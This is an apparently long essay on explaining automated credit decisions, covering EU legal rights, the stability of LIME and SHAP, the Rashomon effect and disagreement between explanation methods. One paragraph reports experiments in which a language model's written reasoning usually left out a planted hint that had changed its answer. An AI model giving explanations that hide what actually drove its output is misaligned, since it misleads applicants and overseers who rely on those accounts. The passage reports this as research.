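That last sentence comes close to describing a counterfactual, but it permits one without requiring it. The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the decision used. "With one loan fewer, approval" does not show that the tree used savings, so a lender would be safer adding a list of the data used. A surrogate that misdescribes the model, however readable, is also hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied".

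The Court said the right is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. Counterfactuals help with this in some cases more than others. An applicant who has only one loan will see at once that the bank's data are wrong if the explanation refers to several. An applicant who thinks it unfair to count loans at all learns how to comply with the rule but gets no reasons for it that they could dispute. A company cannot simply withhold the information as a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

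The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on the output of a high-risk system, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The article entitles the affected person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not prescribe a kind of explanation.

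It is not entirely clear when Article 86 applies. The Act's original timetable, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), set a general date of 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. An amending regulation entered into force in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for certain systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements in the same way. Article 86 is outside those sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in Section 1. A bank could therefore argue that refused applicants cannot invoke the right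 until December 2027, and the courts may have to decide.

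## Stability when the same explanation is computed again

A refused applicant might ask the bank for an explanation twice, a week apart, with the same application and model. Glass-Box would give the same answer both times, because its counterfactuals come from the decision tree. LIME might list income first one week and open loans first the next, and the applicant would reasonably wonder which answer to believe.

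In the Fact Sheets, Sokol and Flach call the missing property *explanation invariance* and divide it into stability and consistency. An explainer is *stable* if it gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same input and model. It is *consistent* if similar inputs get similar explanations from one model, and if one input gets comparable explanations from different models or training runs. Consistency across models raises separate problems, but consistency across similar inputs depends on stability, because an explainer whose explanations vary for one applicant will also give different explanations for two nearly identical applicants.

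Terminology varies between papers. In most of machine learning, "invariance" means that an output does not change under some transformation of the input. An image classifier is invariant to shifts, for instance, if it still recognises a dog that has moved to the corner of the picture. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses "robustness" for agreement between explanations of similar inputs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) calls explanations "unstable" when they differ between similar inputs and "inconsistent" when they differ between runs. The Fact Sheets use these two terms the other way round. A vendor's promise of "stable explanations" is therefore unclear unless the vendor defines "stable".

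### Where chance enters LIME

Some of the segmentation algorithms that divide a photograph into regions for LIME make random choices, so two runs can differ before LIME has altered the image. If the second run divides the picture differently, its numbers refer to different regions and can't be compared one by one with those from the first. This problem doesn't arise with text, because splitting a sentence into words gives the same words every time.

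The random choice of units to switch off is another source of variation between runs. A photograph with eleven regions has 2,048 possible versions, and an explainer that tries 1,000 of them at random fits its formula to a different selection in each run.

With tabular data, chance also enters when the explainer turns a bin back into a number. According to the Fact Sheets, LIME draws the number evenly from the bin, while Garreau and von Luxburg describe a draw from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Either way, the draw can change the model's decision if the model has a threshold inside the bin. The loan tree approves 7 in 15 of the incomes in the refused applicant's bin, so ten copies from that bin will typically include three to six approvals. An explainer could therefore work through all 16 rows of switches and still report different numbers when run again.

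LIME usually shows only a few features, which makes small numerical differences visible. A feature can disappear from the list if its coefficient falls just below another feature's.

### How often two features change places

Suppose that with unlimited copies, LIME's coefficients would approach 0.10 for open loans and 0.07 for savings. With 1,000 copies, each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so about two thirds of the estimates land within 0.06 of the target. The two targets differ by only 0.03. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, savings will get the larger estimate in 36% of runs.

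| Altered copies per run | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs that put savings first | Pairs of runs that disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 36% | 46% |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 24% | 36% |
| 16,000 | 0.015 | 8% | 14% |
| 64,000 | 0.0075 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Quadrupling the number of copies only halves the error, and even with 4,000 copies, more than a third of applicants who asked twice would see the order change. No number of copies will fix the order of an exact tie. Income and open loans each had a Shapley value of exactly −10/24 in the refusal, so a program that estimated those values by sampling would keep putting one or the other first at random. Showing them as equal would be better.

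The Fact Sheets suggest measuring stability by the variance of an explanation over many runs, which for an attribution means the variance of each coefficient. This is the most direct measure, but a reader who sees only the top three features may care more about whether the list stays the same. If one run lists income, loans and savings, and another lists income, loans and age, their overlap is two of the four features named.

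*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines a slightly different measure, the Variables Stability Index. It divides the number of features two runs share by the length of the list, then averages the result over all pairs of runs. The same two runs score 2/3. If a third run repeats the first list, the three pairs score 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and the index is 78%.

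The index should be compared with the score that random picking would give. Two lists of three features picked at random from eight share 37.5% of their entries on average. The loan tree has only four features, so any two lists of three must share at least two, and random picking scores 75% on average. An index of 78% would therefore be almost no evidence of stability for the loan tree, although it would be meaningful for a model with a hundred features.

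The second measure of Visani and colleagues, the Coefficients Stability Index, tests whether a feature's coefficients can count as statistically equal across runs. They derive the distribution of each coefficient and build confidence intervals from it. This index complements the first because the listed features can stay the same while their coefficients change, or the features can change while the coefficients of those that recur stay similar. But coefficients pass a test for equality easily when the intervals are wide. Estimates of 0.10 and 0.02 with a margin of 0.12 each are "statistically equal" mainly because both are imprecise. Reports of this index should therefore include the width of the intervals.

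### What the reruns found

Most of the basic measurements date from 2018 to 2021. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on artificial data, so that they knew which features it should select. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and within each group a different set of three features out of eight determined the label. The researchers trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the three features it selected each time.

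The runs selected different features, as one would expect. The worse problem was that, for three of the six cases, LIME mostly chose the features that the tree used to divide the cases into groups and rarely chose those that determined the label within the group. This happened because LIME drew its copies from so wide a neighbourhood that they fell into several groups, and the dividing features decide which group a copy falls into. When Zhang and colleagues drew the copies for one of these cases from a range one tenth as wide, LIME selected the three right features. Averaging the original 100 runs would have removed the disagreement but kept the wrong features.

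Zhang and colleagues also found cases where LIME's explanations hardly varied. For one newsgroup message, it picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in run after run. They then trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same five features kept coming up, including race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy because they varied little between runs and were the same for both defendants. Both reasons are weak, because two defendants are very few and an explainer that ignored its input and always printed the same five features would pass both tests.

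Visani and colleagues, writing about credit scoring, point out that when a model has many features, all the altered copies end up at roughly the same distance from the original, so LIME's weighting can no longer favour the near ones. When they applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, most of the coefficients were small and nearly equal, which is when features change places most often.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) still treats the problem as open. It notes that LIME's rankings depend on random noise and on the number of samples, and warns that people often overlook this. It adds that LIME works from the model's single best prediction and ignores the model's uncertainty. An explanation can therefore be the same in every run and still create false confidence in a prediction that was little better than a guess.

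### Ways to reduce the variation

Where feasible, running the model on every possible copy removes the sampling error. A photograph with eleven regions needs 2,048 runs, fewer than the 5,000 copies used in the LIME paper's timing tests, but one with twenty regions needs more than a million.

Mathematical guarantees are of little help in choosing a smaller number. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that, for outputs between 0 and 1, the coefficients settle to within an error ε, except with probability η, once the number of copies n satisfies

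n ≳ ε⁻² d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η)

where d is the number of regions, ν is the width of the neighbourhood, and the sign ≳ hides a constant. For eleven regions, d⁷ alone is 19.5 million. The corresponding result in *GLIME* (2023), for a version of LIME with a penalty on large coefficients, contains the factor 2⁴ᵈ, or 17.6 trillion. Both numbers are absurd for a photograph with 2,048 versions. They are amounts that certainly suffice, and much less will usually do. The formula is more useful for its shape: ε⁻² is the rule that half the error costs four times the copies, and e^(4/ν²) is a warning about narrow neighbourhoods. A width of 1 contributes a factor of 55, but a width of 0.5 contributes almost 9 million, because most copies then get a weight near zero and hardly count.

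This creates a conflict, since Zhang and colleagues needed a narrower neighbourhood to find the right features. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the highest stability at which the surrogate still fits the model acceptably near the case, as measured by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Requiring an acceptable fit is sensible, because maximising stability alone would lead to a very wide neighbourhood and an explanation that is no longer specific to the case.

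*S-LIME* (2021) uses statistical hypothesis tests to check whether it has drawn enough copies to guarantee stability, and draws more if it has not. Clear-cut cases should therefore need fewer copies than close ones, but someone has to set a limit for exact ties.

Slack and colleagues keep LIME's estimate and add an interval to it. Their BayesLIME treats each coefficient as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and reports, for example, a range that should contain it with 95% probability. For a defendant in the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 copies, so nobody could tell which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies, sex clearly came first. The method can also predict how many more copies a given precision will take. After a first batch of S copies, the number is

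G = 4s² / (π̄ × [W/z]²) − S

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the surrogate, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, z is 1.96 for 95% probability, and W is the precision wanted. (They call W the width of the interval, but as the formula stands it is half the width.) If s² is 0.02, π̄ is 0.2 and the first batch has 200 copies, fixing each coefficient to within 0.02 takes about 3,640 more, and to within 0.01 about 15,170 more.

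The intervals were fairly accurate. With only 100 copies, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the reference value between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the data set. The counterpart for Shapley values was somewhat less accurate, with a low of 87.9%. Some images of the handwritten digit 4 needed far more extra copies than others to reach the same precision, with a range of 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. This is a good argument against a fixed default number of copies, which will waste time on some images and give noisy answers on others.

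However, the reference value was LIME's own answer with 10,000 copies. The test therefore shows that the intervals predict the explanation LIME will settle on, which can still describe the model poorly. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies, the uncertainty about the coefficients falls to zero but the gap between a straight-line surrogate and a curved model remains. Garreau and von Luxburg found that for certain widths of the neighbourhood, a feature's settled coefficient can cancel out to zero, so a stable explanation may omit a feature that the model uses.

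Another option is to fit the surrogate to similar cases from the training data instead of invented copies. Visani and colleagues describe a method by Zafar and Khan that selects these cases by a fixed rule, so repeated runs agree exactly. But where the training data hold few similar cases, the surrogate may fit the model badly, and the applicants with the most unusual circumstances get the worst explanations.

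### A fixed seed

The simplest remedy is to fix the seed, the number from which a computer's formula for random numbers starts. This takes one line of code, and the same seed gives the same sequence. In their fact sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach suggest either fixing the seed or sampling by a deterministic rule. With a fixed seed, the applicant who asks again gets the same explanation, so LIME satisfies the definition of stability.

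Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeat exactly, but it doesn't make the order of the reasons more reliable. In the example with 1,000 copies, one seed puts open loans first and another puts savings first, and the choice of seed has nothing to do with the applicant or the model. An applicant who gets the wrong order now gets it every time, and no longer sees the order change between runs, which was the only clue that something was wrong. A fixed seed also makes it easy for a bank to choose the explanation it prefers and still present a fully reproducible result. If 36% of seeds put savings first, a bank that would rather talk about savings than loans has an 89% chance of finding such a seed in five tries.

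Recording the seed is still useful because it lets an auditor reproduce the exact numbers an applicant received, provided that the software and its other settings are the same. It also helps engineers compare two versions of a model without mistaking noise for a change. But a test of stability has to vary the seed. The fact sheet itself gives the better standard, which is that explanations should be almost indistinguishable whatever the sample. A simple way to apply this standard is to run the explainer with twenty different seeds and check whether the order stays the same. If the bank has to pick one seed for its official answer, it should use a rule announced beforehand, such as taking the application number as the seed.

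### Explanations that a language model writes

A language model adds a kind of randomness that LIME lacks. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. An early difference, such as "income" instead of "loans" as the first reason, changes the text that the model continues from, so the rest of the explanation can differ too.

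Two answers can give the same reason in different words, such as "you earn too little" and "your income is below our limit", so counting identical words would be a poor test. An evaluator has to list the reasons in each answer first, and can then apply the same overlap measure as for LIME. If one answer cites income and loans and another cites income and age, they share one reason out of three. Listing the reasons introduces its own errors, especially if another language model does it.

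Setting the program to always pick the most probable token, much like fixing a seed, makes the answer vary less, but it also hides from the reader that the second most probable reason was nearly as likely. Two runs can still differ, because tiny rounding differences on the hardware can change a close choice. Rewording the question is a more revealing check, since a sound explanation of a refusal should not depend on whether the applicant wrote "why was I refused" or "what went wrong".

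Agreement between reruns is weaker evidence for a language model's explanation than for LIME's, because LIME at least queries the lender's model again each time. A language model could give the same plausible reason fifty times just because people often give that reason for refused loans. In Anthropic's experiments with planted hints, the written reasoning usually did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. If a model left the hint out every time, its explanations would appear stable despite the omission.

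### When similar applicants need different explanations

The other half of the demand concerns two inputs that are close together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure it with a *local Lipschitz ratio*. If e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the ratio is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a small distance of x (0.1 in their experiments). It is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. No particular value counts as good, so they use it only to compare methods.

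They tested several explainers on tables and images, searching for the nearby input that changed each explanation most. LIME and SHAP were stable when the model was linear but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, slight noise barely moved the network's confidence but greatly changed some explanations, including LIME's. In general, methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than methods that use its gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. But gradient methods could also be unstable. Two photographs of a bull mastiff looked the same and got almost identical probabilities (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet their gradient maps were very different.

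For LIME, the ratio mixes sampling noise with sensitivity to changes in the input. If sampling noise alone changes the explanation by 0.08, the ratio is 0.8 for inputs 0.1 apart and 8 for inputs 0.01 apart, even if the model behaves identically at both. Unless the experimenter controls the noise, a search for the worst case will partly select for unlucky samples. Anyone who uses the ratio on a sampling method should therefore first rerun the method on a single input to see how much of the variation is noise.

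Slack and colleagues used the same ratio to report that their methods were 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP on average, though this figure does not measure agreement between reruns. BayesLIME's average estimate is the same as LIME's when both use the same copies and weights, so the gain probably came from how the copies were chosen. Their method concentrates on copies whose outputs the surrogate predicts with least certainty.

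A more basic difficulty is that a low ratio is not always good. The loan tree refuses an applicant with an income of 36 thousand, 2 loans and savings of 3,000 at age 25, but approves the same applicant at 26. At 25, a true explanation is that one more year would have brought approval, but at 26 this explanation would make no sense. Attributions change just as sharply. Against the earlier reference applicant (income 45 thousand, 1 loan, savings 3,000, age 40), the Shapley values for the 25-year-old are −1/3 each for income, loans and age, because the tree refuses only when the applicant's values replace the reference values for all three. For the 26-year-old, all four Shapley values are zero. An explainer that gave similar explanations for the two ages would be wrong about at least one of them.

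Restricting the demand to neighbours who get the same decision isn't enough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola lean towards this restriction, since they have in mind changes too small to affect the prediction much. But suppose two applicants each have 1 loan, savings of 500 and an age of 24, and one earns 38 thousand while the other earns 37 thousand. The tree approves both. Compared with the original refused applicant, the first applicant's approval is due half to income and half to loans, since either would have been sufficient. The second's is due entirely to loans. Both explanations are correct, even though a difference of one thousand in income moved half of the credit from income to loans.

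LIME with bins can get a good ratio because it misses the tree's income threshold. Its explanations change at the edges of the bins instead, so it gets a worse ratio there, even though the tree has no threshold at those points.

Smoothing has the same problem. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the ratio for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, and for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. The limit is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the copies. Suppose a lender's score rises from 0 to 1 between incomes of 37.5 and 38.5 thousand, a gradient of 1 per thousand. The limit is 0.5 with a spread of 1 thousand and 0.1 with a spread of 5 thousand. The wider spread gives a steadier explanation because it averages over people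 who earn thousands more or less than the applicant. At a sudden threshold like the tree's, the gradient has no upper bound, so the limit no longer applies.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for faults wants to see every quirk of the model. Somebody who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data should get an explanation at least as steady as the model, and perhaps steadier. Sokol and Flach want invariance for this second purpose, since ideally explanations would reflect the phenomenon and not an artefact of one model. A person's risk of default surely doesn't drop on their twenty-sixth birthday, so as an account of risk the jump at 26 is an artefact. But the bank refused the 25-year-old because of that jump, and an explanation that smoothed it away would hide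 the fact most worth contesting.

An explanation of a decision should change only where the model's behaviour changes. When two similar applicants get different explanations, an engineer can check for such a change by turning one applicant's features into the other's in small steps and running the model at each step. If the output, or its response to small changes in the features, shifts along the way, the difference between the explanations may be justified, but if neither shifts, the difference is a fault in the explainer.

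## Agreement across models and explanation methods

If a bank retrains its model on the same records between an applicant's request for an explanation in March and a second one in May, the second explanation can name a different reason for the same refusal. In the Fact Sheets, Sokol and Flach count this as a failure of consistency, and ideally they want explanations to be comparable across explanation methods too. Their argument has roughly four steps:

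1. People build a predictive model to learn about a phenomenon, such as why borrowers default.
2. An explanation passes on, in readable form, what the model has picked up about that phenomenon.
3. The phenomenon does not change when an engineer retrains the model or installs a different explainer.
4. If the explanation changes anyway, it must reflect an artefact of the model or the explainer, so it ought not to change.

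As with similar applicants, requiring explanations to agree across models suits somebody who wants to learn about borrowers, but a refused applicant wants to know why one particular model refused them. If the March model refused because of income and the May model because of savings, the same explanation would be false for one of them. EU law supports the applicant here, since the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure that the lender actually applied.

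### Two equally accurate loan models

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. It counts an income of at least 38,000 as high, and savings of at least 2,000 as high. One model approves everybody with a high income, and another approves everybody with high savings.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Income model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 450 | 405 | Approve | Approve |
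| High income, low savings | 50 | 25 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, high savings | 50 | 25 | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, low savings | 450 | 180 | Refuse | Refuse |

A model is right when it approves a borrower who repaid or refuses one who defaulted. Each model is right for 725 borrowers, or 72.5%. No other rule based on these two facts can do better, because exactly half of the borrowers in the two mixed groups repaid.

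Both models refuse an applicant with an income of 36 thousand and savings of 500. Compared with a reference applicant for whom both are high, the income model's Shapley values are −1 for income and 0 for savings, and the savings model's are the reverse. The counterfactuals differ as well (an income of 38 thousand, or savings of 2,000). All of these explanations are sound. Averaging the attributions to −½ each would produce agreement, but it would describe neither model. (Conditional Shapley values would also bring the two closer together, because they give credit to features that merely go along with the one a model uses.)

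A researcher can conclude from the disagreement that these records cannot show whether income or savings matters more. But an applicant who saves another 1,500 on the savings model's advice, and reapplies after the bank has switched to the income model, is refused again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2020 that found that counterfactual advice in general can fail under an equally valid model. A bank could test its advice on several equally accurate models before giving it. Here, raising both income and savings to the thresholds would satisfy both models, but the applicant would have to do more than either model requires.

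### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Breiman already illustrated it with the varying attributions of the input features. Sokol and Flach instead use the name for explainers that give conflicting accounts of the same event.

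Researchers now usually define a *Rashomon set*, the collection of models that come close to the best:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error in the class of models, and ε is the tolerance. The income and savings models both belong to the set even when ε = 0.

Models in the set can make different decisions about the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. One measure is *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least two models disagree. The two loan models disagree on 10% of cases, which are the borrowers in the two mixed groups. Models can also make the same decision for different reasons, which comparing their decisions would not reveal. The loan models do this for all 450 borrowers with low income and low savings.

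In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difference. They trained neural networks in pools of 100 on three tabular and two image data sets. The networks in a pool differed only in their random starting weights, only in the order of the training cases, or only in dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training). In a further pool, all three varied.

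On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, but ambiguity reached about 50%. This overstates how much any two networks disagree, because a photograph counts as ambiguous if even one network dissents. Two networks that are each right 86% of the time can disagree on at most 28% of photographs, since at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ambiguity was typically below 20%.

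Apicella and colleagues took pairs of near-best networks that gave the same answer and counted how many top features their attributions shared. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in training order or dropout. The pattern was similar for four attribution methods, so it is unlikely to be caused by any one method. The contrast was weaker on images, but the study used a different type of network for images than for tables, so its results can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network.

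A larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights tended to leave the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those few disagreed most about both their predictions and which features mattered. So an engineer can't use the number of good models to estimate how much their explanations will vary.

Some of the variation in explanations after retraining comes from the explainer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this from the effect of retraining on four tabular data sets, two of them about credit. They retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model fixed while drawing new background samples for SHAP, with five runs each. On the two small data sets (392 and 988 records), retraining generally caused more disagreement, which makes sense because a small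 data set leaves more room for different models to fit it. On the two large ones (about 45,000 records each), the explainer's sampling caused more. The balance also depends on how many background cases the explainer uses, which was 100 per run in this study. If a bank with 45,000 records sees its explanations change after retraining, it should therefore check the effect of sampling before attributing the change to the model.

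The choice of measure also matters. Hwang and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions can be small even when the top feature changes. For example, if income and savings get 0.10 and 0.09 in one run and 0.09 and 0.10 in the next, the distance is only 0.014, but the applicant sees a different main reason.

When equally good models have different explanations, this can be an early warning that they will behave differently under new conditions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which are programs that choose a series of actions, and used a formal check to confirm that they behaved identically in the original setting. Their attributions differed, and so did their behaviour when conditions changed. Similarly, if the bank started lending to students with family savings and little income, the savings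 model would approve many of them and the income model would refuse them. Forcing the two models' explanations to agree beforehand would have removed the warning of this difference.

People who want to learn from data can instead study many near-best models together. *VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can now list the complete set of near-best models (the Rashomon set) for decision trees and for generalized additive models (sums of separate curves, one per feature), but can only sample part of it for neural networks. They can then examine how important a feature is across the whole set. For the loan records, this would show that a model can rely fully on income or ignore it without any loss of accuracy, which is much more informative than either model's attribution alone.

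*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the more modest approach of fixing the concepts used in a model's explanations, the attribution method and the meaning of "absent". A new training run still yields different parameters, but explanations of both versions use the same terms, so they can be compared even though they are not equal. That is probably as much as anyone should ask of explanations of individual decisions.

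### How practitioners meet the disagreement problem

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead looked at the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

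Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Two explanations of the refused loan illustrate how the measures differ. The first ranks income first, then open loans, savings and age, and its top three features all count against the applicant. The second swaps the order of income and open loans, and counts savings in the applicant's favour. The last column of the table gives the average score for two random rankings of seven features, when the top five are compared and each sign is set by a coin toss.

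| Measure | What it counts | Loan example (top 3 of 4) | Random rankings (top 5 of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared top features | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same feature, position and sign | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the orders of chosen features | 0.80 | 0.00 |
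| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The same two explanations thus agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on the COMPAS data and found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures. Chance alone also raises these two measures the most, as the last column shows.

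The study compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. The sample sizes were large enough for the explanations to settle, so sampling noise between repeated runs cannot account for much of this disagreement. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values) had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored the same marked regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

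In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the KernelSHAP method 67% of the time and the gradient × input method 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had the better theory or the more recent paper (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

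Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits. One interviewee who had seen two explanations of a loan denial thought the model could be trusted if bankruptcy counted towards the denial, as in one explanation, but not if it counted against it, as in the other. But a model may really have learned something absurd, like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign, and people who discard explanations that look wrong will miss such errors.

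The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution at all, but this figure appears to rest on only the 14 participants who met such conflicts at work and described how they dealt with them. Seven had a personal rule for picking a method and five had no answer, which together make up the 86%. The other two proposed measuring fidelity to the model. That is the best of the suggestions, but *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that established measures typically require known correct attributions, artificial benchmarks or a single model to evaluate, which limits their use on real data.

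### Whether the methods answer the same question

Much of the disagreement has a harmless cause. Suppose a lender's score is

score = 0.02 × income + 0.10 × savings

with both amounts in thousands, and the applicant has an income of 36 and savings of 0.5. Three common methods then give three different attributions, even though the formula is simple and none of them makes an error.

| Method | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
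|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.10 | How much does one more thousand add to the score? |
| Gradient × input | 0.72 | 0.05 | How much does the whole amount add, compared with having nothing? |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has 40 and 3 | −0.08 | −0.25 | How far does each amount put this applicant behind the other one? |

Income comes first in one row and second in the other two, and it counts for or against the applicant depending on the comparison. This also explains a pattern in the results of Krishna and colleagues. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad's averaged gradients, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along the path from a reference point to the case. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. For a linear score with a reference point of zero, the methods within each group give identical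 results, but the two groups measure different things.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise traces misreadings to the choice of reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and calls the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". I think this is right only when nobody has stated a purpose. An applicant who asks whether another thousand in income or in savings would help more has a definite question, and for this lender the gradient answers it. Disagreement between two methods is evidence of an error when they are supposed to compute the same quantity under the same assumptions.

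*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explainers part of a model's training, so that an engineer can set how much disagreement to accept. This changes the model to make the explainers agree. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, because explainers with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

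Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can tell a user what the model does when a feature changes. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if the attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the reference cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

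Suppose two models use income as their only feature, and both give a score of 0.4 for an income of 36 thousand and 0.7 for the reference income of 45 thousand. By completeness, income must get an attribution of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 in both. In one model the score rises steadily between these incomes, so a small raise from 36 thousand increases the score, while in the other the score falls before it rises, so a small raise lowers it. The attribution alone cannot distinguish the two models.

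The theorem generalises this. For any two behaviours that a user might want to distinguish near the case, there are models of each kind that get the same attribution for the feature in question. For any rule that guesses the behaviour from the attribution, the worst success rates on the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than a coin toss.

This needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave as required near the case and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the behaviour.

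The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that attributions are useless for the models people train in practice. It compares different models that have the same attribution. It does not concern disagreement between explanation methods, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as proof that such disagreement is unavoidable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, using ten networks for each. The tasks were to tell from an attribution whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but all methods were near chance on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so they are weak evidence about explanations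 that use larger regions. The results on tables are more troubling, because a loan applicant who reads an attribution as advice is trying to tell how changing a feature would affect the output.

They recommend changing the feature and running the model instead. Suppose a score can move by at most 5 points over the range that interests the user, and the user wants to detect a movement of 1 point or more. By their formula, a single feature then needs five randomly chosen tests for a 92% chance of detection. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 runs for about the same chance, so a vague question requires far more runs than a precise one.

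### One surrogate for several classes

Explanations can conflict even when one method explains one prediction. For a photograph, LIME usually fits a separate linear surrogate for each of the two or three most likely labels, and the same region may count towards several labels to different degrees. Sokol and Flach object that users have to relate these explanations themselves, without a sound basis for doing so.

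The objection is a little too strong. If the surrogates use the same altered copies, weights and regions, least squares guarantees that subtracting one list from the other gives the correct list for the difference between the two labels. This guarantee fails when LIME shortens the lists and keeps different regions for each label. A user who sees "ear, muzzle" for one breed and "tail, muzzle" for another cannot know whether the ear had no influence on the second or LIME dropped it to shorten the list.

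LIMEtree replaces the separate surrogates with a single regression tree whose leaves hold an estimate for every label of interest. Suppose the tree first tests whether a ball in the picture is visible. The leaf for a visible ball might hold 0.8 for "tennis ball" and 0.1 for "retriever", and the leaf for a covered ball 0.1 and 0.7. This one test explains why one label's estimate rises as the other's falls. Rules, feature importance, what-if answers and counterfactuals all come from the same tree, so they can't contradict each other about what the tree does. Sokol and Flach wanted this because mixing several methods in a conversation can produce inconsistencies that damage trust.

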